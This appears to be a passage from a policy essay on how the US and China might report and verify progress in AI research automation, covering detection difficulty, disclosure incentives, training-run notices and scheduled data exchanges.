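Research automation happens inside companies, and outsiders see little of it. A satellite photo of a data center doesn't show whether the research ideas inside come from people or from AI. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* similarly observes that missiles and warheads have detectable signatures, while algorithms are much harder to count, let alone assess. The US government might not know either. Its voluntary review under the June order covers cyber abilities before a model's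 release, so it could miss a model that a company used only for its own research.

The incentive to report is also weak. The other side can't see the milestone, so it is unlikely to misread a company's silence. But the risk of disclosure would be near its highest, because a rival would learn that the reporting country was about to pull ahead. The rival might then hurry its own program or try to sabotage the leader's.

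Governments could instead require reports of a related event that is easier to identify, such as a company's decision to let an AI system train its successor without human approval at each stage. They could also adopt Ruhl's proposal for notice of major training runs, since a company knows in advance how much computing power a run will use. Like missile launches, both events are planned and leave less to judgment, but the other country would still see little of them. Any computing-power threshold for reporting training runs would also need regular revision, because later models may achieve the same results with less.

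The two governments could promise to exchange the same few measures of research automation every six months, whatever the measures showed, and to meet whenever a figure passed an agreed level or either side asked. Fixed dates would be easier to verify than milestones, because each government would know at once if a report was missing, even though neither could fully check the other's figures. The US–Soviet naval agreement also scheduled its reviews by date. A US–China agreement would have to be in force well before the figures became alarming, because a government that already believed it was winning would have little reason to sign.
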